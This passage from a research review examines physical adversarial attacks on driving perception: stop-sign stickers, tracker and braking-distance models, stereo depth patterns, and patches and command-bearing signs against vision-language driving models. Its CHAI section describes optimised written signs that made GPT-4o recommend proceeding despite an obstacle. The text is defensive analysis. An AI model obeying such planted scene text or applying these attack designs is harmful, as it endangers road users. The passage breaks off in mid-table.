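Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although sign memory should make appearing attacks easier. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, reports tests of appearing attacks on cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses software that generates images from written descriptions to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as road signs.

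The team tried DiffSign on cars from two leading brands, with two types of sign in different positions, and reports an overall success rate of 97%. As in Wang's tests, the attackers did not know the cars' sign-recognition models. This is strong evidence that black-box transfer can work on commercial systems. The 97% rate doesn't contradict the 6.67%, because the attack had a different goal and used a newer method. A hiding attack on the same cars would have shown how much of the difference comes from the goal.

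The patterns may also succeed partly because they resemble real signs. An image generator that has learned what stop signs look like can easily draw something close to one. In the team's user study, 68% of participants mistook the patterns from an earlier generator-based attack for real signs. DiffSign tries to avoid this by suppressing recognizable features such as the word STOP and the numbers on speed limit signs. The more a pattern still looks like a sign, the less its success is evidence of a special weakness in the car's model.

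Tests on cars remain uncommon even in recent work. *The Outline of Deception*, published a month after DiffSign, used public classifiers and A4 prints. The production cars in the tests described here were all ordinary cars with a driver. Driverless taxis use different software, which is just as closed to outsiders, so neither the 97% nor the 6.67% is a good estimate of how often such patterns would fool them.

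## From a misread camera frame to a missed stop

Most published stickers fooled public detectors in many video frames but failed on production cars. This is partly because of what a car does after detection, since a misread frame matters only if the car still has not registered the sign by the time it is too close to stop.

### Published stickers in a simulated car

For their closed-loop study, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying stickers from three earlier attacks, by the teams of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia, and set them up beside a road. Because a car passes a sign at the roadside, they filmed along the lane rather than moving straight towards the sign, as earlier teams had. They filmed on sunny days, from 45 to 4 meters away, divided the approach into nine distance bands, and ran at least 400 frames per band through each detector.

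The team fed the resulting detection rates into a driving simulator, where a virtual car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. For each frame, the simulator started with a correct detection and randomly deleted it at the rate the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The tracker, planner and controller then used the remaining detections. The team made ten runs per combination and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

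Eykholt's sticker had the highest success rate at the model level, 71.2% on YOLO v2. The rates for Jia's and Zhao's stickers were 41% to 53% on newer versions of YOLO, but Zhao's reached only 5.2% on Faster R-CNN. None of the attacks caused a violation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) had already reported the same result for two of them in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*.

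The explanation lies in the braking distance. A car with speed *v* that slows down at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

A car braking hard, at 6 meters per second squared, needs about 10 meters to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. A sticker that works only at closer range than that works too late to prevent a stop. Zhao's sticker made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 53.1% of frames on average, but between 15 and 20 meters the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had therefore picked up the sign before a car at 30 mph had to brake.

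Eykholt's sticker had even less effect at the distances that matter for stopping. Beyond 20 meters, YOLO v2 missed even the untouched sign, and between 10 and 20 meters it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the untouched one. The sticker hid the sign only within 10 meters, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop.

However, the zero comes from a limited set of tests. The paper counts only speeds at which the car always stopped for an untouched sign, and its detailed results omit YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The sticker with the 71.2% rate therefore has a detailed result at only one speed.

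The zero violation rate also depends on hard braking. At a gentler 3.4 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 35 mph needs 36 meters to stop. At that rate, Jia's original sticker on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. Some of these violations may be due to the detector rather than the sticker, since YOLO v5 detected even the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 meters.

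### How a tracker gains and loses a sign

Two numbers largely determine how a tracker responds to missed frames. The tracker starts following an object after *H* detections in a row and drops it after *R* misses in a row. Wang's team tried the settings used by Apollo (*H* = 4, *R* = 6), by Autoware, another open-source driving program (*H* = 3, *R* = 5), and by a research tracker (*H* = 4, *R* = 40). A hiding attack has to prevent *H* detections in a row or, if the car is already tracking the sign, cause *R* misses in a row.

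The second task can be very hard. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that drops an object after 60 misses, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The paper equates this with an attack succeeding on more than 98.3% of frames, which no earlier attack had come close to doing. Even an attack with that success rate would often fail if misses were independent from frame to frame, because the chance of 60 in a row would be only about 36%.

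The same paper describes a faster attack, which shifts an object's box instead of removing it. The tracker can then follow a false path and lose the real object. This took only two or three consecutive frames on average. Trackers therefore protect well against scattered misses, but less well against attacks designed to fool them.

### Stickers designed for the braking distance

Wang's team then corrected the two design flaws described earlier, the unrealistic mix of sign sizes and the neglect of the braking distance.

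A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, a camera takes the same number of frames in every meter of road. The sign barely grows in the image as the car moves from 40 to 39 meters away but grows by a fifth from 6 to 5 meters, so most frames show a small sign. The share of frames at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², which makes a sign 40 pixels wide four times as common as one 80 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had given all sizes equal weight, but the team weighted them by 1/*s*².

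The second change made the search easier by limiting it to the stretch of road between the farthest point where the detector can find an untouched sign and the braking distance. In a simulated test of Eykholt's method, a pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded in 68% of frames at 10 to 15 meters and 81% at 15 to 20 meters. A pattern computed for signs up to 416 pixels wide succeeded in at most 1% of frames at either distance.

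The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Relevant range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia's, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Jia's, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Jia's, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
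| Jia's, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Jia's, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average, but the six results range from 10% to 100%. The 10% result is one violation in ten runs, and the team got it only after adding a penalty that favors smooth areas of color.

The YOLO v5 detection rates explain why speed made such a difference. The redesigned sticker in this table is the version without the smoothing penalty.

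| Distance from the sign | Untouched sign | Original sticker | Redesigned sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

At 35 mph, the car has to detect the sign while it is still more than 20 meters away, and the detector hardly ever found the redesigned sign at that range. At 25 mph, the car can detect the sign as late as 10 meters away, and between 20 and 10 meters the detector found it almost every time.

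At 30 mph, the outcome depends on the band from 15 to 20 meters, which the car crosses in about seven frames. Suppose the tracker needs four detections in a row. The run can start in the first frame, with probability *p*⁴, or in one of the next three frames after a miss, so the chance of getting it is

*p*⁴ × (1 + 3(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.528, this is about 19%. The car should then run the sign about 81% of the time, close to the 80% in the simulation.

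These results weaken the skeptical reading of the first experiment. Tracking limited the effect of errors from stickers designed without considering the car, but it often failed against stickers designed around the car's braking distance. Tracking was not a general safeguard even against attacks that had not been redesigned. In the same simulator, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%.

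The redesigned attack still assumes that the attacker knows the detector, and it was tested on a chain of research software in a simulator, not on a real car. Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their first result, which showed no violations, as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on physical hardware.

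### Sign memory and the two formulas

A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of its leaving view. Wang and colleagues tested four car models and found that many production cars keep a sign in memory for much longer. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where the sign had stood.

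Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait. Their displays changed only as they passed the place where the sign had been. Car 1 did not keep the stop sign in memory in any trial. Only two of the cars read stop signs, so the evidence for stop-sign memory comes from a single model.

The formulas given earlier for hiding and appearing attacks use the same chance of success in every stretch of the approach, but the full model lets it vary. If a car at speed *v* needs a time *t* to register a sign, each stretch is *v* × *t* long, and an approach of length *d* contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) of them. With *x*ⱼ as the chance that the attack works in stretch *j*, the formulas become

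hiding success = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₘ

and

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) … (1 − *x*ₘ)

If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign, which must work in all five, succeeds on 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of drives. Making a sign appear, which must work in at least one, succeeds on 96.9%. When the two attacks have equal success rates per stretch, making a sign appear is never harder, because an attack that works in every stretch also works in at least one.

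Wang and colleagues applied the model to measurements of Eykholt's sticker against YOLO v2. In six 5-meter distance bands, from nearest to farthest, the detector missed the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames. These rates average 56.8%, but if each band counts as one stretch, their product is only 0.65%, largely because of the 10% rate between 5 and 10 meters.

A car that takes longer to register a sign has fewer chances to do so, which helps the attacker. At 30 mph, a car crosses each 5-meter band in 0.37 seconds. If it needs a full second to register the sign, each band covers only 0.37 of that time, so the formula raises each band's rate to the power 0.37, and the product becomes about 15%. Because outsiders do not know the true registration time, the team averaged over three speeds and 20 registration times up to one second, which gave 6.6%.

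That figure describes whether the sign gets into memory at all, not whether the car can stop. For a car at 25 mph, only the four bands beyond 10 meters matter for braking. Their product is 15.5%, compared with 19.7% for the untouched sign. In this case, the model shows no added danger from the sticker, and the danger it does show comes from the detector's short range.

The model can reverse the ranking of attacks. When the attacker knew the detector, Zhao's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as Zhao's appearing attack, but with sign memory, estimated success is 45.1% of drives for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. On six detectors unfamiliar to the attacker, the estimates are 12.4% and 64.2%. The nested design that Zhao's team introduced for appearing attacks also helps much less per drive than per frame. When Wang's team added it to an attack that used Eykholt's method,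 average success per frame rose from under 70% to over 80%, but estimated success per drive rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

The effect of a misclassification attack depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones, which Wang's team did not test. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work in the stretch farthest from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, an altered speed limit sign has to fool the car in the last stretch before the car passes it.

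### When the stretches are not independent

The stretches are not independent, because the print, the sunlight and the camera stay much the same throughout a drive. A badly printed sticker is therefore likely to fail in several stretches, and a well-printed one is likely to work in several.

Suppose a sticker works in 90% of stretches on half of all drives, when the light is favorable, and in 10% on the other half. The average is still 50%, but over five stretches hiding now succeeds on (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 = 29.5% of drives instead of 3.1%, and appearing succeeds on 70.5% instead of 96.9%. This narrows the gap between the two attacks from 93.8 to 41 percentage points.

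A hiding attack's success rate over whole drives cannot exceed its success rate in its weakest stretch. If each 5-meter band is one stretch, Eykholt's sticker can hide the sign from YOLO v2 on at most 10% of drives, however strongly the stretches are linked. The correction matters most for a sticker that works fairly well in every stretch.

Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), patches in simulated drives caused failures that lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. If each frame failed independently, runs of about seven frames would require a failure rate of around 86%. A run that long could make Apollo's tracker drop an object, but not the research tracker that requires 40 misses.

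In a simulator, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made Apollo fail to detect the vehicle ahead for periods of varying length, as described in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, accordingly define dangerous errors as patterns over a whole drive, such as missing an object within 20 meters in at least 30% of frames.

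Detections that cluster within a stretch can also help the car. Wang's simulator scattered the detections at random, so the car at 30 mph often failed to get four in a row. If a real detector missed the redesigned sign for the first half of the band and found it for the second, the car would get four in a row nearly every time. The simulated violation rate of 80% could be too high, but only video of complete approaches, with the frames kept in order, can show whether it is.

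### False signs without sign memory

The appearing formula applies to a car that stores a sign after one brief reading. Some production systems react quickly. According to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, a projected image had to appear for only about 125 milliseconds to fool a Mobileye system, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 2 meters.

Other driving software is harder to fool. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a simulated car with a false stop sign hidden in a picture of a red flower. The car's driving program, Simlingo, uses a language model to interpret the camera's view. The picture stopped the car much as a real sign did when it was shown at full size on a signpost.

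A smaller version of the picture on a pedestrian's T-shirt never stopped the car in ten runs, although the program reported stop signs more often. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture also failed to stop the car when they stood still. When they walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

In the controls, two walking pedestrians in plain shirts stopped the car once in ten runs, and two wearing the flower without the computed pattern stopped it three times. With so few runs, the difference between three and five could easily be chance. The experiment still shows that a false sign may have to persist if the software does not simply store its first reading.

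### Maps, other sensors and the driver

A stored map could block most hiding attacks. Suppose a car stops whenever its camera detects a stop sign or its map lists one, and the map contains 95% of the signs. A sticker that hides a sign from the camera on 40% of drives would then hide it from the car on only 2%, provided the gaps in the map are unrelated to the sticker.

That rule would not help against a false sign, because the camera alone could still stop the car. If the car required both sources to agree, it would ignore the false sign but also drive past a temporary stop sign missing from the map. As with sign memory, the rule that protects best against hiding attacks leaves the car open to appearing attacks.

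Few ordinary cars seem to have this protection, judging by the websites and manuals that Wang and colleagues checked. This is weak evidence, because carmakers do not have to describe their software in manuals. The survey also did not cover driverless taxis. For attacks that hide pedestrians, Wang and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar, which would make the attacks harder but not be a complete defense.

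In most cars with sign recognition, the driver does the braking and is the main safeguard against a missed stop. The driver is a weaker safeguard in a car that normally stops by itself. At 30 mph, such a car would start to brake gently about 26 meters before the stop line, and hard braking has to start by 15 meters. A driver who waits to see whether the car slows down therefore has 11 meters, or about 0.85 seconds, to notice the failure and brake. If the car instead brakes for a false sign, the driver must recognize the mistake and override the braking before a following car gets too close.

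### Half a second of false depth

Other attacks make the car misjudge the distance to an obstacle rather than misread a sign. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) did this with simple repeating patterns, such as stripes, that can be designed without machine learning.

The attack targets stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two lenses set side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

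*D* = *fB* / *s*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the lenses and *s* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimeters, an object 10 meters away shifts by 12 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software can match one stripe with its neighbor. It then measures a shift of 16 or 8 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 or 15 meters.

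University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a real driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The attack lasted half a second and triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. On one commercial camera, the team made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers less than 6 meters in half a second.

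Half a second is far less than a hiding attack needs against a car with sign memory. Emergency braking has to react quickly, because waiting for more frames could mean hitting a real obstacle. A brief false reading can therefore be enough to trigger it, as with a false stop sign. The stripes show that an error lasting a few frames can make a car brake, but they do not show that a sticker can hide a stop sign.

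Adding another sensor may not remove the flaw. The team also tested a model that combines stereo cameras with lidar, and the university reports the same basic flaw across the sensors, algorithms and models in the study. The flaw can also cause errors without an attacker, for example when a car passes a fence with evenly spaced bars.

In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that textures which misled stereo software in digital pictures did poorly as physical patches when simply repeated. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a computed texture over an object's surface to blend the object into the background. The texture led a full set of driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

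## Newer vision models and defenses against patches

Most of the cars and simulators described so far had a separate detector for signs. Newer driving systems use one large model for more of the work. A vision-language model takes pictures and text and produces text, so a driving program can use it to describe what is ahead and suggest what the car should do. An end-to-end model turns camera pictures into a planned path without first listing the objects in the scene.

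Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer vision models are also vulnerable to patches, but in a different way. Patches made for older networks have little effect on them, while patches designed for the newer models often work, at least in tests on a computer. Some of these models also follow written commands on signs, which older detectors could not do.

### Patches against vision-language models

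In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) argue that newer vision-language models are safer. They trained six of these models to read German road signs, then showed them signs with shadows computed to cause misreadings. The models' accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, while two smaller networks without language lost 39 and 73 points. Before the training, none of the six read more than about 31% of the clean signs correctly, so general knowledge alone did not make them good at reading signs.

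However, the shadows were computed to fool other networks, so the result shows that the vision-language models resist attacks meant for those networks, but not that they resist attacks in general.

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) took 992 driving photographs without a stop sign and digitally inserted a patch meant to make a model report one. They couldn't see inside the commercial models, so they used public image encoders as stand-ins. These are networks that summarize a picture as a list of numbers. Their program adjusted the patch until the encoders gave the patched scene similar numbers to a picture of a stop sign. The table compares the success rates with those of two older patch methods.

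| Model | IAP (older) | DAPatch (older) | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 5.0% | 8.8% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o would seem almost immune if it were judged only by the older patches. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. A search that makes the scene more like a picture of a stop sign may also produce part of a stop sign, and the same may be true of the DiffSign patterns that fooled production cars.

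*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested patch attacks on three vision-language models built for driving. The simulated patches hung on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a highway billboard. The attacker could only send pictures to a model and read its answers, and needed about 6,000 queries to make each patch. With a patch, the models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted, to accelerate towards a pedestrian or turn into a barrier, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without one, they gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

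At the crosswalk, a model called LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but gave the unsafe advice to accelerate in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. Checking that a model has noticed a hazard is therefore not enough to show that it will act safely.

The paper's timings are harder to accept. It reports 8 to 12 frames per drive, taken half a second apart, starting when the patch becomes visible. But a car at 85 km/h covers the 80 meters to the billboard in 3.4 seconds, enough time for only about seven frames.

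The same group then tested whether a patch made for one of these models would work on the others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found that patches kept 73% to 91% of their effect when used on a different model. They worked in 79% to 89% of frames on the model they were made for and in 65% to 79% on the others. The team suggests that similar image encoders explain much of this. If many carmakers built on the same few public encoders, one patch could affect several brands, though the tests on commercial cars gave little reason to expect this. So far, the evidence comes from three open models in a simulator.

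### Attacks on end-to-end planners

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four end-to-end planners that choose a path in similar ways. A network turns the camera images into an overhead map of the scene. The planner then scores every path on a fixed list of up to 16,384 and picks the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 0.62 and a dangerous one 0.60, an attacker only has to shift the difference by a little more than 0.02 to make the planner choose the dangerous path. None of the four then checks the chosen path for collisions.

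The team, which had full knowledge of the planners, changed each pixel of the front camera's picture by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, causing collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. An attacker would need access to the camera feed to do the same, which a sticker does not provide. The team also simulated patches on other vehicles, which had much less effect on some of the planners. *UniAda* (2026) also used digital changes too faint to see to cause steering errors in three end-to-end systems.

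None of these driving tests put a patch on a road sign. An end-to-end planner has no "stop sign" output to suppress, so an attack that hides a stop sign should be measured by how often the planned path crosses the junction without stopping, which these experiments did not measure. They show that the new models can be misled through the camera, but not that a few stickers on a stop sign would mislead them.

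### Signs with written commands

A computed pattern makes a model misperceive the scene, whereas a written command works when the model reads it correctly and treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate network to design the command, and models that read text better may be easier to control this way. People can read the sign too, but may see no reason to remove it.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, found that simply holding up a sign often fails. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o ignored a sign with the word "Proceed" but followed the same word in different colors. The team therefore wrote a program that tries many combinations of wording and color on a set of pictures and searches further among the most successful. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, but must be able to query it and must know its task and the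 standing instructions the driving program gives it.

On street pictures that the program had not used, the signs raised the rate at which GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command from 2.1% to 81.9%. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose only from 33.1% to 51.3%. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's larger increase to its better reading of text.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. When the aim was to make the car proceed, randomly chosen phrases in optimized colors worked on GPT-4o in 58.3% of cases, compared with 66.2% for optimized phrases in plain colors and 84.2% when both were optimized. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples the team shows. In another example, GPT-4o recognized a real stop sign but recommended turning left when a command sign was nearby.

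In the physical test, another robot blocked the path of a small robot car, so the correct answer was to stop. The team used the car's camera to photograph the scene in different positions and light, with and without a printed sign.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o says to proceed | InternVL says to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the robot in front | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

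In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. The team removed the whole board for the "no sign" pictures, so a blank or irrelevant sign would have made a stronger comparison. But a blank board is unlikely to account for a rise from 4% to about 90%.

Burbano and colleagues also tested a computed patch on a drone that had to choose a safe roof to land on. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. In the simulated drives above, by contrast, the bus-shelter patch usually worked even though it covered less than 1% of the picture at 10 meters. The tasks, models and search methods all differed, so the two results don't establish how vulnerable vision-language models are to patches in general.

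None of these teams tested a consumer vehicle or a driverless taxi, and GPT-4o and InternVL are general models not trained specifically to drive. Whether a production system would obey a sign depends on how much its maker lets the language model decide. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines a different problem, in which text in a scene makes a robot's model reason for too long.

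Making the model ignore text is not a workable defense, because cars need to read temporary signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a household with a few known users, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, which is much harder than filtering words.

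### Training on attacked pictures

The most common defense against computed patterns is adversarial training, in which engineers add pictures containing such patterns, with the correct labels, to the training set. The network learns to classify signs despite the patterns, but it often becomes less accurate on clean signs.

In the 2025 tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, adversarial training raised one small classifier's accuracy on attacked signs from 56% to 69% but lowered its accuracy on clean signs from 95% to 74%. For the second classifier, accuracy on attacked signs rose from 23% to 60% and accuracy on clean signs fell from 96% to 68%. By these figures, the training improves the first classifier's overall accuracy only if more than 62% of signs have been altered, and the second's only if more than 43% have. On real roads almost every sign is clean, so both classifiers would make far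 more mistakes after this training. Other versions of the method may reduce accuracy on clean signs less, but they involve the same trade-off.

Defenses that need less computation clean up the image before the network processes it, for example by compressing it or smoothing out fine detail. These are also unreliable. In one test on German signs with stickers, JPEG compression raised one network's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 9.0.

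### Detecting and masking patches

Another approach is to detect patches and either reject the picture or cover the suspicious area. In an April 2026 study, Kumar and Agarwal tested how well detectors recognize patches they were not trained on. They inserted ten different patches into everyday photographs, trained a detector on one patch at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

The best detector was about 99% accurate on familiar patches. On unfamiliar patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on the other, and image noise lowered it by another 5 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on the training patch, with the same detector averaging 73% after training on one patch and 86% after training on another. The paper warns that the 99% figure can give "a false sense of security".

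Even 80% accuracy would be too low for a car. If the errors fall equally on clean and patched pictures, a car that passes 100 clean signs in a day will raise about 20 false alarms. The maker could set the detector to react only to very suspicious pictures, but the detector would then miss more patches. The study used no road signs, and its patches were not designed to avoid detection.

If a sticker lies over the lettering on a stop sign, masking the sticker also removes the lettering. If the sign reader then fails to recognize the sign, the result is the same as that of a successful hiding attack.

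### Defenses with a guarantee

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer for a given picture. PatchCleanser, one of the methods Kumar and Agarwal list, covers parts of the picture with masks that are large enough and close enough together that at least one will hide a single patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser's procedure for comparing the labels of the masked pictures always arrives at the correct one, whatever is printed on the patch.

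The proof applies only to a single patch within a size limit, so it doesn't cover larger stickers or Eykholt's attack on detectors, which used two separate stickers. Many signs will get no guarantee at all because the classifier misreads them when two masks hide part of the face. Checking every pair of masks also takes a lot of computing, since 36 mask positions give 630 pairs. Detectors are harder to protect than classifiers because the defense also has to guarantee that they find the sign.

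Some methods based on random noise can also offer a guarantee, but the noise can make a picture harder to read. In one test on American signs, such a defense lowered a network's accuracy on clean signs by 72 percentage points.

### Learning from a larger model

Vision-language models are slow for a moving car. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that one took 851 milliseconds to process a picture on a data-center chip. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 meters in that time. A newer model took 80 milliseconds, within the 100 that driving systems usually aim for, but it also ran on hardware that would be hard to fit in a car.

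MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to give a small network some of the larger model's resistance. Their August 2026 study had a vision-language model describe each kind of sign in a sentence, such as an octagonal red sign that means a mandatory stop. A text encoder then turned the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers. During training, the small network minimized

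*L* = *L*(label) + λ*L*(description) + μ*L*(name)

The first term penalizes wrong labels, the second pulls the network's summary of a picture towards the description of the correct sign, and the third uses the similarity between sign names to make the labels less rigid. Both weights, λ and μ, were 1. After training, the engineers discard the text parts, so the network runs as fast as before.

The meaning of the text seems to matter. One network's accuracy on shadowed signs rose by 12.5 points with real descriptions but fell by 6.4 with irrelevant text. The method also improved accuracy on digitally stickered signs for all four networks and both sets of signs. Each of the nine simpler defenses in the comparison made at least one result worse. But the method's gains on stickered signs were only 2 to 8 points, and the networks still misread 31% to 54% of them.

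In the physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its face, and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 meters away. Four networks each read the four photographs. Correct readings rose from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16, but the 16 readings were not independent trials because they came from four photographs of one sign. Even the longest distance was very short for a road test, since a car at 30 mph covers 4.58 meters in about a third of a second.

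An older idea is to change the sign instead of the network. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed surrounding a sign with a "defensive patch", a computed border that makes the sign easier to classify in snow or under attack. They report average accuracy gains of more than 20 points. Road authorities would have to fit these borders to every sign, and an attacker could alter them too.

### Attackers who know the defense

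A test with existing stickers shows only how a defense copes with attackers who have never heard of it. An attacker who knows about the defense can include it in the search. Against a patch detector, the program would look for a pattern that minimizes

*J* + *cD*

where *J* is the attacker's loss, as in Robust Physical Perturbations, *D* is the detector's suspicion score and *c* sets the balance between them. Each adjustment then makes the pattern both more effective and less suspicious. If the defense changes pictures at random, the attacker can average over those changes, just as Expectation over Transformation averages over viewpoints. If the defense is a different way of training, the attacker computes the pattern on the retrained network.

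Designing an attack for its target can completely change the result, as happened with PhysPatch on vision-language models and with Wang's redesigned stickers in the driving simulator.

Keeping a defense secret makes an attack harder, as the many failed attacks on commercial cars suggest. But the same software runs in thousands of cars that anyone can buy, and Tencent's researchers extracted it from a Tesla. Extracting the software from one car may expose the defense in every car that runs it.

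A defense can still be useful if an attacker who knows about it can beat it, because it may force that attacker to use a larger, more noticeable sticker. Only a test against such an attacker can show how much larger the sticker must be. In the distillation study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed their attacks on other networks, so their result of 12 of 16 applies only to transferred attacks. They left attackers with direct access to the defended network to future work.

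### What vehicle rules ask of makers

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity in the European Union, Japan and other places that use UN vehicle approvals, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must have an approved process for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. For each new type of vehicle, they must assess the risks, protect against them and test whether the protections work. The regulation lists threats to consider, mainly attacks on a vehicle's communications, software and data, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer. It doesn't require a test with altered signs, so a manufacturer will run one only if its own risk assessment shows a need for one or the approval authority asks for it.

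UN rules on automated driving began with narrow functions. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where stop signs are rare. UN negotiators prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, which authorities audit and check with track and road tests. A maker whose vehicle depends on reading signs would have to explain how the vehicle handles misread signs, whether the cause is a sticker or mud.

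The EU AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples. This duty does not apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules under that law.

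## Who would alter a sign, and how signs fail without an attacker

How much a carmaker should spend on defenses against stickers depends partly on how likely anyone is to use one. Skeptics such as Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag instead. Court records describe deaths in crashes where a stop sign was missing, but there is no known confirmed case of someone maliciously putting a computed sticker on a road sign. Signs also fail without an attacker, and driverless cars have driven past stop signals that nobody had altered.

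### Simpler ways to spoil a sign

The table compares a computed sticker with four simpler ways to interfere with a stop sign.

| Method | What it takes | What people notice | Reliability | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed sticker | A printer, a public model, some programming and ideally a matching car for tests | Something like graffiti | Hid the sign in 2 of 30 combinations on production cars | Vehicles that read signs by camera |
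| Removing or flattening the sign | A wrench or a hard push | A missing sign, if they know the junction | Defeats any sign reader | Everyone at the junction |
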